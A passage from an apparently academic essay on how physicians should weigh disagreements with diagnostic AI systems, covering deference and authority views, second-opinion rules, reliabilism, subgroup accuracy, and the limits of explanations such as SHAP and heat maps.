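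Kempt and colleagues are more convincing on how physicians may respond if they have to justify every conflict with the system. Some may stop proposing rare diagnoses because the system will probably contradict them. Others may wait for the system's recommendation and then agree with it to avoid a conflict. In both cases the hospital loses the independent judgment that made the comparison useful.

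### Following an authority

A system that is clearly more reliable than its reviewer isn't her peer, and some philosophers think she should stop weighing its answer against her own. Pozzi and colleagues quote Arnon Keren's definition, on which an authority's word gives a person both a reason to believe something and a reason to disregard her other evidence about it. Linda Zagzebski has defended the same idea, known as *preemption*, in which the authority's judgment replaces a person's own reasons rather than being added to them.

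*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the "track-record" argument for this position. If a source reliably outperforms you, you will be right most often if you always adopt its answer, because any compromise gives weight to your less reliable judgment. Suppose again that a system is right in 90 percent of cases and a reviewer in 80 percent, with independent errors. In 1,000 cases they differ 260 times, and the system is right in 180 of those. A reviewer who always defers is right 900 times. If she overrides the system in a random half of the disagreements, she gains 40 correct answers and loses 90, which leaves her with 850.

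But suppose she can pick out 60 disagreements in which she is right 40 times. If she overrides the system only in those, she gains 40 and loses 20, and ends with 920. The argument for preemption therefore assumes that she can't tell her good disagreements from her bad ones. That may often be true, because she is right in only 31 percent of all the disagreements and would need to find a group in which she is right more than half the time.

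Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch apply the idea to medicine. In the passages that Pozzi and colleagues quote, they say that a practitioner who meets her epistemic obligations will align her verdict with a superior system's. They are troubled by this because they think it would violate central principles of patient-centred medicine. They also allow that a doctor's practical know-how may sometimes excuse her for departing from the system's recommendation. Pozzi and colleagues reply that calling this an "excuse" means treating trained clinical judgment as inferior from the start. Clinicians can come under pressure to defer even if they don't know these arguments. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study from 2025, observes that once people think of an AI tool as an "expert guide", they will find it hard to justify ignoring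 its output.

Lange accepts that some systems could be authorities but rejects preemption. An authority may not have considered everything the reviewer knows, and a system's excellent record makes it easy for her to assume that it has. People can also become stuck with a bad authority. They may notice hesitation or inconsistency in a human expert, but a system can fail without any such sign. And a doctor who replaces her reasons with a bare output has no basis left for her diagnosis.

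These objections don't all count equally against a hospital system. The worry about bad authorities applies more to a feed or chatbot that shapes what someone reads all day than to an embolism detector whose results the hospital can audit. The loss of a basis matters even if the diagnosis is correct. Funer (2022) argues in *The Deception of Certainty* that a patient's trust in a physician as an authority depends on the physician being able to give reasons when asked. Funer's example is a patient who wants to know what the published risks of a Covid vaccine mean in their own case. A physician who can only report that the system recommends the vaccine can't answer that question.

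### Lange's conditions and what a reviewer can check

In place of preemption, Lange proposes a *total evidence* view. The system's output is a weighty reason that the user combines with her other reasons. She should withhold or revisit deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence that the system is systematically biased or keeps making the same error.
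- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees with it.
- She has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

If none of the four conditions applies, the reviewer defers, and her own reading of the scan has no effect on the outcome, however carefully she made it. This default brings Lange's view closer to preemption than the name "total evidence" suggests. The third condition, that a comparably reliable person disagrees, has the opposite effect for an experienced reviewer. Dr. Parker performs about as well as PE-TER, the fictional adviser on lung clots, so she counts as such a person herself. She could withhold deference every time they differed, and the rule doesn't cover what she should do instead.

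Dr. Parker can check some of the conditions even when the system is opaque. She can partly check validation, for example, by asking for records of whether the developers tested PE-TER on patients with kidney disease. She would struggle to detect bias or repeated errors on her own, because she sees too few patients of any one kind and often doesn't learn what happened to them. The hospital can do this for her by comparing outputs with outcomes for each group of patients. Another doctor's opinion is easy to get if there is time. A second system's opinion is even easier to get, but that system may have learned from the same data and so repeat the same error.

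The fourth condition is the hard one. If Dr. Parker knows that nobody entered the patient's fear of anticoagulants into the record, she can be sure that PE-TER didn't take it into account. But the old bleed is in the record, and PE-TER may have weighed it properly, given it almost no weight, or missed it. Kempt and Nagel mention a simple test for such cases, which is to change an input and see whether the output changes. If PE-TER recommends the full dose with or without the bleed, Dr. Parker learns that the bleed didn't change the recommendation, but it may still have counted heavily. An accurate explanation would be most useful to her here.

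Lange concedes that few current systems meet the standard for an authority, which includes sustained accuracy, continuing checks on reliability, and a way for users to notice when one of the conditions applies. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems come closest.

### Treating the output as a reading

Pozzi and colleagues prefer not to assign authority to either party. In their view, a system's output usually needs interpreting alongside what else is known about the patient, and cases where it can stand alone, such as some screening for diabetic eye disease, are exceptions. This comes close to treating the system as an instrument. Doctors don't expect a thermometer to give reasons, but a reading of 39 °C still changes a doctor's mind about a patient who feels cool to the touch. To use the reading well, the doctor needs to know how accurate the thermometer is and what might distort the reading,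 such as a hot drink.

Some ethicists whom Kempt and Nagel discuss regard diagnostic AI as a tool, so they treat a contrary output as contrary evidence, with no disagreement to resolve. Kempt and colleagues answer that "tool" is the wrong word for something that may do most of the cognitive work in a diagnosis. That description is fair, but it doesn't show that a reviewer should reason differently about the system's outputs. She can treat the output of a very sophisticated process as evidence, just as she does with a laboratory report.

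The instrument model fits treatment recommendations less well. PE-TER's "full-dose anticoagulation" combines an estimate of the risks with a judgment about whether a new clot would be worse than a bleed. A thermometer reading contains no such judgment. If PE-TER reported the two risks separately, Dr. Parker could weigh them with the patient, but she can't separate the estimate from the judgment using the recommendation alone. *Computer Says*, an editorial by Starke, Drogt and Jongsma on humility in medical AI, suggests that systems should display their uncertainty and mark a "scope boundary" where a decision also depends on the patient's own experience.

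One system can also play several of these roles at once. PE-TER might be an authority on whether the scan shows a clot and a peer on how to treat the average patient who has one, but it is neither when the question is how much this patient dreads the drug.

### Defer, override or ask another physician

Whether the system is a peer, an authority or an instrument, hospitals need to know what physicians should do when they disagree with it. Pozzi and colleagues group the existing proposals into three: defer to the system, override it, or ask another physician. They find each one too crude.

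Pozzi and colleagues argue against deferring to the system because studies often inflate claims that AI outperforms doctors, good performance doesn't by itself make a system an expert, and a doctor has to answer to the patient for the decision. Their case against overriding is less direct. The guidelines they cite, from the American Medical Association and the World Health Organization among others, require that a person be *able* to override a system. Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that none of those they quote recommends overriding whenever a person disagrees, but object that the guidelines don't specify when it is appropriate, so people may do it simply because they dislike algorithms. They cite a 2015 accident on the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, an English theme park, where staff overrode a computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. They admit that comparable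 medical cases are poorly documented.

Kempt and Nagel make the most definite proposal, the *rule of disagreement*. If the system's diagnosis contradicts that of the physician in charge, she must get a second opinion from another physician. If the system agrees with her, she need do nothing more. The rule keeps much of the saving expected from AI. With the embolism detector described earlier, it would require another reader for about 16 percent of the flagged scans and 3 percent of the clear ones.

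Pozzi and colleagues object that a patient with an embolism may not be able to wait. The other physician might also recommend a third treatment, such as a drug that dissolves clots, which would leave three opinions to reconcile. It is also not obvious why a second human should settle a dispute with a system that has a good record.

Whether the second physician can settle the disagreement depends on how often the two physicians make the same mistakes. Suppose the system is right 90 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, each physician is right 80 percent of the time, and all three err independently. When both physicians contradict the system, it is right only 36 percent of the time, so following the physicians is the better choice. Now suppose that whenever the first physician is wrong, there is an even chance that the second is wrong too. The system is then right in 56 percent of the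 cases where both physicians contradict it, and patients would do slightly better if the physicians deferred to it. Physicians who trained together and see the same misleading scan could easily share mistakes that often.

Jongsma and Sand object to the rule for a different reason. They think agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does, so they argue that the rule should also require another physician when the first physician and the system agree. Diagnosis would then take longer than it did before the hospital bought the system, and they consider this a considerable reason to reject the rule.

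A hospital needn't spend the same effort on every case. In the melanoma data, the physician was nearly five times as likely to be wrong when the system disagreed as when it agreed. A hospital could send every case of disagreement to another physician, along with a random sample of the cases where the first physician and the system agreed. The sample would catch some of the errors they share and show how common those errors are.

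### The case for a fixed procedure

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol is desirable, because disagreements have too many sources. They want clinicians to treat a disagreement as a sign of real uncertainty, and use it to reconsider, gather more evidence or adjust the treatment. This has some merit, since Dr. Parker may well think of the short course of anticoagulants only because PE-TER contradicted her. But the benefits of disagreement depend partly on what the parties share. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) recommend that people who build and test AI systems exchange the justifications behind their judgments as well as the judgments. A clinician who disagrees with an opaque system gets its judgment without the justification.

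Leaving everything to the clinician's discretion has its own drawbacks. Pozzi and colleagues criticise the guidelines on overriding for doing this, but their own advice is open to the same criticism, because it says that what to do depends on context, the patient's condition and the physician's knowledge and confidence. It also relies on clinicians to combine a system's output sensibly with their own view. The radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues studied had that discretion, and on average the system's predictions did not make them more accurate.

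Leaving the decision to the reviewer's discretion isn't neutral either, because it can give them a motive to defer that has nothing to do with whether the system is right. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst when an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and defend her decision, and she may be liable if the nodule turns out to be cancer. A rule that sent the case to a colleague would at least spread the burden.

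A protocol could also prescribe different responses to different kinds of disagreement. It could require the physician to record her own judgment before she sees the system's, and then to state what she thinks the disagreement is about. If the system lacked a relevant fact, she would enter it and run the system again. If the disagreement was over how to read the scan, she would call another physician. If it was over which risk is worse, she would ask the patient. Pozzi and colleagues reject a single rule, but they say that different sources of disagreement call for different responses, so they might accept such a procedure. For an embolism, the hospital would also have to decide in advance how long Dr. Parker may wait for a colleague before she has to act alone.

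## Can a reviewer be justified in following a system without seeing its reasons?

If no colleague is free in time, Dr. Parker has to decide with what she has. She can see the patient, PE-TER's recommendation and perhaps a figure for how often its advice is right on average. She doesn't know which facts about the patient the recommendation rests on, or how much each counted.

Philosophers disagree about whether a reviewer can be justified in following a system without seeing its reasons. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) contrasts two views. On the first, a person is justified in believing an output only if someone has shown how the system reached it and she has reason to accept that account. On the second, it is enough that the output came from a reliable system. The evidence of reliability can then come from outside the system, from tests, past results and the competence of the people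 who built it. A doctor who trusts a blood count without knowing how the analyser works relies on the second kind of justification.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for the second view in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. But treatments based on plausible theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London adds that doctors' own judgment is often opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses may be unable to explain exactly how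 they decided on the adjustment.

London concludes that tested accuracy should come first in fields like medicine, where causal knowledge is incomplete, and calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". London's argument requires regulators to limit each system to tasks it has been tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular uses, and developers to find out where it becomes inaccurate.

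In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one. This matters even if only outcomes count, because a very accurate system can't improve them if clinicians won't use it.

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on this dispute from six years and found neither a consensus nor a trend. They mostly side with London, except where a system acts without a clinician. They also argue mathematically that the best explainable system can't outperform the best system overall, because explainable systems are a subset of all systems. That is true, but a hospital chooses among the few systems on sale, and it needs to know how well its doctors perform with each.

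Some papers question the comparison with prescribing a drug without knowing how it works. A drug's effects usually carry over from a trial to ordinary practice, whereas a classifier can do much worse at another hospital in the same city. A psychiatrist can also say why she chose lithium for a particular patient, even if she can't explain how it works.

A more important difference here is that a machine recommendation, unlike lithium, can contradict the doctor using it. London's examples show that a doctor may use something that works without knowing why it works, but they don't show when she should give up her own judgment for an unexplained one.

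### Evidence that a system is reliable

*Process reliabilism*, a theory developed by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán and Formanek adapted it to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019), under the name *computational reliabilism*. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend it to medicine. In their example, medical staff may believe that a chemotherapy dose is right because a reliable system calculated it, even though nobody can follow the calculation. They take over four indicators of reliability:

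- Verification and validation compare the system's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis tests whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of the model.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations shows how well the methods behind the system have worked before.
- Expert knowledge covers the judgments of specialists who assess the system and its results.

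Durán and Jongsma consider expert knowledge especially important in medicine. They doubt that a separate explaining program could solve the problem, because the reviewer would need grounds for trusting that program too. They also count transparency as a further indicator. At one point they call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require it.

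On this view, a good score isn't enough to justify following a system. Durán discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a measure called AUC, so if you picked one photo from each group at random, the network would rate the "criminal" one higher about 95 percent of the time. Durán mistakenly treats the figure as the share of photos classified correctly, but still denies that facial features justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal.

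That seems right, but the reason can't just be that no theory connects faces with crime, because aspirin also lacked a theory. A better reason is that doctors gave aspirin to people in pain and saw the pain ease, while Wu and Zhang tested their network only on a collection of photos. The labels were also poor evidence, since someone can be wanted or convicted without having committed a crime.

Durán and Jongsma also separate believing an output from acting on it. Suppose a reliable system detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. As with the small clot, physicians could accept the same risk estimate and still choose different treatments.

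### What the doctor can tell the patient

Critics of opaque systems reply that a clinician has to answer for what she does. Some of the papers that Blackman and Veerapen reviewed argue that she neglects her duty if she relies on a prediction to treat a patient without knowing its basis.

Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, recount an anecdote about a woman whose cancer was gone after gruelling chemotherapy. Her doctors told her that, according to a prediction system, another round would make a recurrence much less likely. They pressed her to accept, but they couldn't tell her how the developers had trained the system, which cancers it was most reliable on, what factors it had used or when anyone had last evaluated it. She was weighing its prediction against the misery of another round.

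Only one of those four gaps, the factors behind the prediction, concerns the system's reasoning. Good documentation could have filled the others. If the doctors had known that such predictions were right for nine out of ten patients with her type of cancer, they could have given her the same sort of reason they give for trusting a blood test. She would still have had to decide whether the lower risk was worth the misery.

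Blackman and Veerapen think a clinician may be able to justify her decision even if the system's output is unexplained. If she has other knowledge, she can weigh the output alongside it and explain her own reasoning to the patient. Without that knowledge, she couldn't judge whether an explanation was any good, so having one wouldn't help her.

The first half of this argument works best when the system's output fits what Dr. Parker already knows. When she disagrees with the system, her other knowledge counts against its output. She can easily tell the patient why she favours monitoring. If she defers, she would have to say that she would have advised against the drug, but the system is usually right. The patient could reasonably ask whether it is usually right about people with bad kidneys and a history of bleeding.

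### Reliable on average, unreliable here

Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 95 percent of 1,000 patients. Fifty of the 1,000 have both kidney disease and a history of bleeding, and the system is right for only 60 percent of those fifty. The reviewer is right 80 percent of the time, both for those fifty and for the other 950, and her errors are independent of the system's within each group.

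| Patients | Number | System right | Disagreements | System right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without both conditions | 950 | 920 (97%) | 208 | 184 (88%) |
| Kidney disease and past bleeding | 50 | 30 (60%) | 22 | 6 (27%) |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 230 | 190 (83%) |

Going by the bottom row, the reviewer should defer, but if her patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding, the system is probably wrong and she should override it. Always deferring gives 950 correct answers, while overriding only for these patients gives 960. They are 5 percent of all patients but account for nearly 10 percent of the disagreements, so average accuracy is a worse guide to disputed cases than to the rest.

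This is an instance of the *reference-class problem*. Every patient belongs to many groups, and the system may have a different accuracy in each. For Dr. Parker's patient, the group could be everyone over 70, everyone with kidney disease or everyone with a small clot. Durán borrows the philosopher William Alston's idea that a reliable instrument usually gives good results over "an appropriate range of cases", but this doesn't settle which range is appropriate for this patient.

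A narrower group may fit the case better, but it has fewer records from which to estimate the system's accuracy. Thirty correct answers for 50 patients are compatible with a true accuracy of about 46 to 72 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). That whole range is below the reviewer's own 80 percent, so she can still conclude that she is more likely to be right. If she narrows the group to five patients over 70 with small clots, and the system was right about three of them, the range is about 23 to 88 percent, which is too wide to show whether she or the system is more likely to be right.

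The reviewer's 80 percent is an average too. If these patients are difficult for everyone, she might be right about only 55 percent of them. The system would then be right in about 55 percent of their disagreements, and she would do slightly better by deferring, even though it is much less reliable here than usual.

Blackman and Veerapen reply that a clinician can compare her patient with the people in the training data, just as she would with the participants in a drug trial. This works for age or ethnicity if the developers publish the figures, but less well when failures depend on something nobody recorded. Theunissen and Browning describe a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about 90 percent accurate on sharp, well-lit, centred images. In real clinics many images were blurred, dark or off-centre, and the system did far worse on them or couldn't read them at all.

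Opacity makes it harder to choose the right group, because which similarities matter depends partly on what the system bases its output on. If PE-TER gives no weight to kidney disease, its record with kidney patients is worth checking separately. If it takes proper account of the disease, a broader group may be good enough. So knowing how the system works is of some use even to a reviewer who cares only about reliability.

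### What a hospital can explain

Theunissen and Browning think that neither accuracy scores nor explanations of single outputs give doctors adequate grounds for relying on a system. They propose an *institutional explanation*, in which the organisations that design and deploy a system say why it is reliable, for whom and under what conditions. The explanation covers what the designers meant the system to do, how clinicians helped to shape and test it, where its performance is uncertain, and when someone will next audit it.

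They illustrate this with a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The prediction was accurate, because doctors treat people with asthma more aggressively, but it would be a dangerous guide to who needs treatment. Theunissen and Browning argue that an explanation of a single prediction would merely have named asthma as the main factor. Doctors needed to know that the predictions assumed each patient would get the usual care. (Seeing asthma named as a protective factor would at least have made a doctor suspicious, so the two kinds of explanation can work together.)

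An institutional explanation can also go out of date. Early in the Covid pandemic, many hospitals used an algorithm from the company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think using it was defensible at first, when the alternatives were no better. They think it was no longer acceptable to rely on the algorithm without a new test eight months later, when the virus, the patients and the treatments had all changed.

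Dr. Parker might find it most useful to have a separate accuracy figure for patients with kidney disease and past bleeding. She could use it without knowing how the system works, but only if someone had counted those patients separately.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes topical acne treatments to adults without an office visit. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before they receive it, reviews prescriptions afterward up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The system must compare well with physicians to gain this independence, whether or not anyone can follow its reasoning.

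According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases. This is encouraging, but agreement is an imperfect measure of reliability. If the clinicians saw the recommendations before deciding for themselves, some may have gone along with them. The measure also counts every disagreement against the system, even when the system was right and the clinician was wrong. To find those cases, someone would have to follow up on how the patients' skin responded.

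The reference-class problem arises here too. Suppose the system is right only 60 percent of the time for a group that makes up 5 percent of patients. The first stage would include about five patients from this group, and the system would have an 8 percent chance of getting all five right. By the 500th patient, the group would number about 25 and the system would have made around ten errors on them, but physicians might miss the pattern unless they sorted the errors by type of patient.

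The pilot's narrow scope offers some protection. The system can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and the programme excludes severe acne and oral drugs. This probably leaves fewer unusual cases that the average doesn't reflect, and a poor choice of cream usually does less harm than a poor choice of anticoagulant. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants relief from regulation but expressly rules out any state endorsement of the system.

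After the first 100 patients, no physician has to agree before a patient gets a prescription. Any disagreement emerges later, when it may lead the company to improve the system but can't change the original prescription. The pilot therefore tests whether the system is good enough for general use, not what a physician should do when she disagrees with it about a particular patient.

### When two reliable sources disagree

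Computational reliabilism has the same limitation. If a system that is right 95 percent of the time justifies belief in its outputs, then a doctor who is right 80 percent of the time is presumably justified in believing her own judgment. When they disagree, she would have a justification for each answer, even though the two can't both be true.

A reliabilist can respond by assessing the rule the reviewer follows when she and the system disagree. In the example above, the rule "always defer" gives the right answer in 83 percent of all disagreements, but in only 27 percent of those about patients with kidney disease and past bleeding. Accuracy in disagreements is the right kind of figure for her purpose, but she still has to choose which group of patients to calculate it for.

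Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, assess the reviewer and the system together, under a fixed procedure for combining their judgments. A patient is justified in accepting their joint answer if the whole process is reliable. One sign of reliability is synergy (which they call complementarity), meaning that the pair makes fewer errors than either would alone. But a process can be reliable without synergy, since a reviewer can't improve on a perfect system, and two poor judges can do better together and still be unreliable.

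Synergy can also cost more than it is worth, so Ferrario and colleagues subtract the cost of achieving it:

net gain = (errors of the better party alone − errors of the pair) − *λ* × cost.

*λ* is the number of avoided errors that the institution requires for each unit of reviewer time. In the example, the system alone makes 50 errors. If the reviewer decides the 50 difficult cases and the system decides the rest, they make 40, a gain of 10. At six minutes per case, this takes her five hours. If the hospital wants at least one avoided error per hour (*λ* = 1), the net gain is 10 − 5 = 5. If she had to assess all 1,000 patients to achieve the same result, it would take her 100 hours, and the net gain would be 10 − 100 = −90.

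Ferrario and colleagues concede that measures of synergy summarise past cases and don't establish whether a decision-maker should rely on the system, herself or another source in the present case. They also accept that an average can hide failures in subgroups. In their view, past success is evidence for trusting the procedure, which should include a way of handling disagreements and rules for calling in a second reviewer.

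This could give a patient good reason to trust the clinic, but Dr. Parker still has to do her part of the procedure. If nothing about the case seems unusual, the outcomes of past disagreements between PE-TER and doctors like her are probably her best guide, and could justify deferring without an explanation. If she thinks the old bleed makes this patient different, those outcomes can resolve her worry only if they include enough patients who had bled. Otherwise she still needs to know whether PE-TER took the bleed into account, which she can't learn from more evidence that it is generally reliable.

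## How could an explanation settle a disagreement?

Dr. Parker might learn from an explanation whether PE-TER took the old bleed into account. In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann and colleagues claim that explainability can resolve disagreements because it allows this kind of check. Whichever side is wrong, the expert can see whether the factors behind the recommendation make clinical sense.

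They add that this works mostly for systematic errors, such as those a system makes on patients unlike the people in its training data. Random errors, which they trace to noise and recording mistakes in medical data, are much harder to identify. That seems right. If a system misjudges everyone with kidney disease, an explanation may reveal the fault. But if it weighs every factor sensibly and the patient happens to be an exception, the explanation will look the same as it does when the system is right.

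Amann and colleagues distinguish explaining how a system works in general from explaining a single prediction. Doctors know the chemistry behind a blood test, for example, but can't explain an individual result. Dr. Parker needs an explanation of PE-TER's recommendation for this patient. That explanation will be enough only if she combines it with something she already knows.

### A false input

A system can give a wrong answer because someone entered a wrong fact. In 2016 a New York State parole board denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017) attributes the denial to a high score from COMPAS, a program that rates how likely a person is to reoffend. Rodríguez found an error in one of the inputs, but he couldn't show how it had affected his score because the company that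 makes COMPAS keeps the program's weights secret. The next year he went back to the board with the same faulty score and won parole anyway. Such cases are probably not rare, since *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) describes data-entry errors as extremely common.

Rodríguez knew the correct fact but not how much weight it had. Suppose instead that a hospital system displays its weights. It estimates the risk that a patient with an infection will need intensive care, and recommends a transfer when the risk is above 50 percent. It works in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), so it can add the contributions of separate factors.

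| Factor | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.0 |
| High lactate (a sign that tissues are short of oxygen) | +1.5 |
| Low blood pressure | +1.5 |
| Total | +1.0 |

A total of +1.0 corresponds to a risk of 1 / (1 + *e*^−1.0), or 73 percent, so the system recommends a transfer. The doctor thinks the patient can stay on the ward. She sees the blood pressure on the display and knows that the cuff was too large, which can make a reading falsely low. A nurse measures again with the right cuff and finds a normal pressure. Without the 1.5 points for low pressure, the total is −0.5 and the risk 38 percent. The system's own arithmetic now supports the doctor, and the dispute is over. (The second measurement matters, because a faulty reading doesn't prove that the true pressure is normal.)

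This subtraction is exact only if the model is additive, meaning each factor contributes the same amount whatever the others are. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes ordinary attributions as each feature's *average* contribution over a baseline prediction. In a non-additive model, that average can differ from how much the prediction changes when one factor changes.

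Suppose that high lactate or low pressure alone adds 2.5, but the two together add only 3.0 because they often reflect the same problem. SHAP, a common method, averages each factor's contribution over the orders in which the factors could be added. Low pressure adds 2.5 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes after lactate, so its average is 1.5. Lactate's average is also 1.5, so the display is identical to the one above. But with the pressure corrected, the total is −2.0 + 2.5 = +0.5, which gives a risk of 62 percent, and the system still recommends a transfer. A doctor who instead subtracted 1.5 from the original total would wrongly conclude that the system's recommendation now matched her own judgment.

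It is safer to enter the correct blood pressure reading and run the system again, which works for any model and needs no explanation. The explanation is still useful because it draws the doctor's attention to the reading in the first place.

Now suppose that both readings are correct, the model is additive, and the doctor thinks this level of lactate should add only 0.3. Her total would be −0.2, which gives a risk of 45 percent. The display shows where she and the system differ, but it doesn't show whether the system's 1.5 or her 0.3 is the better figure. To find out, she would need to check the records of past patients with the same two signs and see whether the share who needed intensive care was closer to 73 or 45 percent.

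### An irrelevant feature

An explanation might also show that a system relied on something unrelated to the patient's health. Amann and colleagues describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital that seemed very good at identifying high-risk patients from X-rays, but did badly elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine the hospital used for patients in intensive care.

Spotting this kind of fault is harder when nobody knows what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers to use false cues. In one case, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so the tag indicated the age group. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for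 use.

Explanations helped participants detect the problem only if they knew in advance which false cues the classifier might be using. Even then, only one of the three kinds of explanation helped, and only when the cue was visible. That kind measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user, such as a striped pattern, affects the classifier's output. In separate tests, heat maps and similar attributions sometimes suggested that a classifier relied on a false cue when it didn't.

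The reviewer therefore has to suspect the right feature and know that it is irrelevant. Even then, the recommendation may be right for the wrong reason, as Fok and Weld (2023) point out in *In Search of Verifiability*. A doctor who sees a heat map centred on a hospital tag has good grounds for ignoring the output, but she still has to make the diagnosis herself.

### A fact left out and a finding missed

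Sometimes the reviewer has information that the system lacks. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) asked people to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. Participants tended to mix their own prediction with the algorithm's in the same proportion every time, whether or not they had useful information that it lacked. This raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent. In a second experiment, telling participants which features the algorithm used cut the error by 25 percent, even though its inner workings remained hidden.

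Even an explanation that only lists PE-TER's inputs would show Dr. Parker whether the system uses past bleeding at all. If it doesn't, she has a clear reason to depart from the recommendation, but she also needs some idea of how far. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it didn't use, instead of asking for their own forecast. If past bleeding is on the list, the list can't show whether PE-TER gave it enough weight.

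The reviewer may also have missed something. If PE-TER marked a second clot in another branch of the artery, Dr. Parker could look at the scan again and see it for herself. She could do this without trusting PE-TER, as long as she had the skill to recognise a clot once she looked in the right place.

Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, suggest that a system could do this without making a recommendation, by picking out a few facts from each record for the person to consider. The person can check these facts because the system can only select from what is already in the record, but a poor selection could still mislead her. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes, choosing up to ten features for each home cut the error by more than half compared with showing the same features for every home. It also did better than showing all 43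 features, because some details mislead a reader who takes them at face value. The readers were mathematical models, so the result shows what highlighting could achieve but not how people would use it.

### The same evidence on both sides

An explanation can also show that the system had no new information. In the earlier example of the faint shadow on an X-ray, the radiologist should give the flag much less weight if the system was mostly responding to the same shadow. A heat map over the shadow would help her avoid counting it twice, a mistake that Amin and colleagues call *correlation neglect*, but only if she knows what her own estimate is based on. She would still not know whether she or the system had read the shadow better.

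An ordinary heat map doesn't separate what the system adds from what the radiologist has already seen. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* proposes an attribution method that does, by measuring how much each feature contributes to the information a prediction adds to the person's own decision. In principle, it would give little credit to a shadow that radiologists already use well and more to a texture they can't see.

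### Answers that are easier to check than to find

These routes work best when the reviewer can check for herself what the explanation points to. Fok and Weld base a general theory on this, arguing that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer, and that merely describing how the system reached the answer usually doesn't help with that.

Their main example is a maze. A system reports that there is a way through. Without an explanation, the person has to solve the maze, trust the system blindly or ignore it. If the system marks a path, she can follow it with a finger and see whether it crosses a wall. This check works whether or not the marked path reflects how the system searched. Computer scientists study many problems like this, where a solution may take very long to find but little time to check.

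The check has limits even in a maze. A marked path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is no other way through. A path to one exit also doesn't show which of three exits is closest. Fok and Weld expect that the person would need to see the shortest path to each.

The same kind of explanation can be more useful for checking some answers than others. If a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer at once. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, the reader can't confirm the classification without reading the rest of the review, which may be scathing.

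Even an inaccurate system can help a person who can easily check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a person who labels images correctly 80 percent of the time, and a system that is right only 10 percent of the time but lets her see when it is right. She accepts those answers and works out the others herself, so her accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 percent.

Fok and Weld support the theory with a tally of 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, the person and the system together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well with just the recommendation and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, when the results were already known.

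Research on human groups points the same way. When a group works on a mathematical puzzle, one member with the right answer can be enough, provided that member can demonstrate it. Psychologists give four conditions for this:

- The members share a system of words or mathematics.
- There is enough information to reach a solution.
- Those who couldn't solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution.
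- The member who has the solution has the ability, motivation and time to show it.

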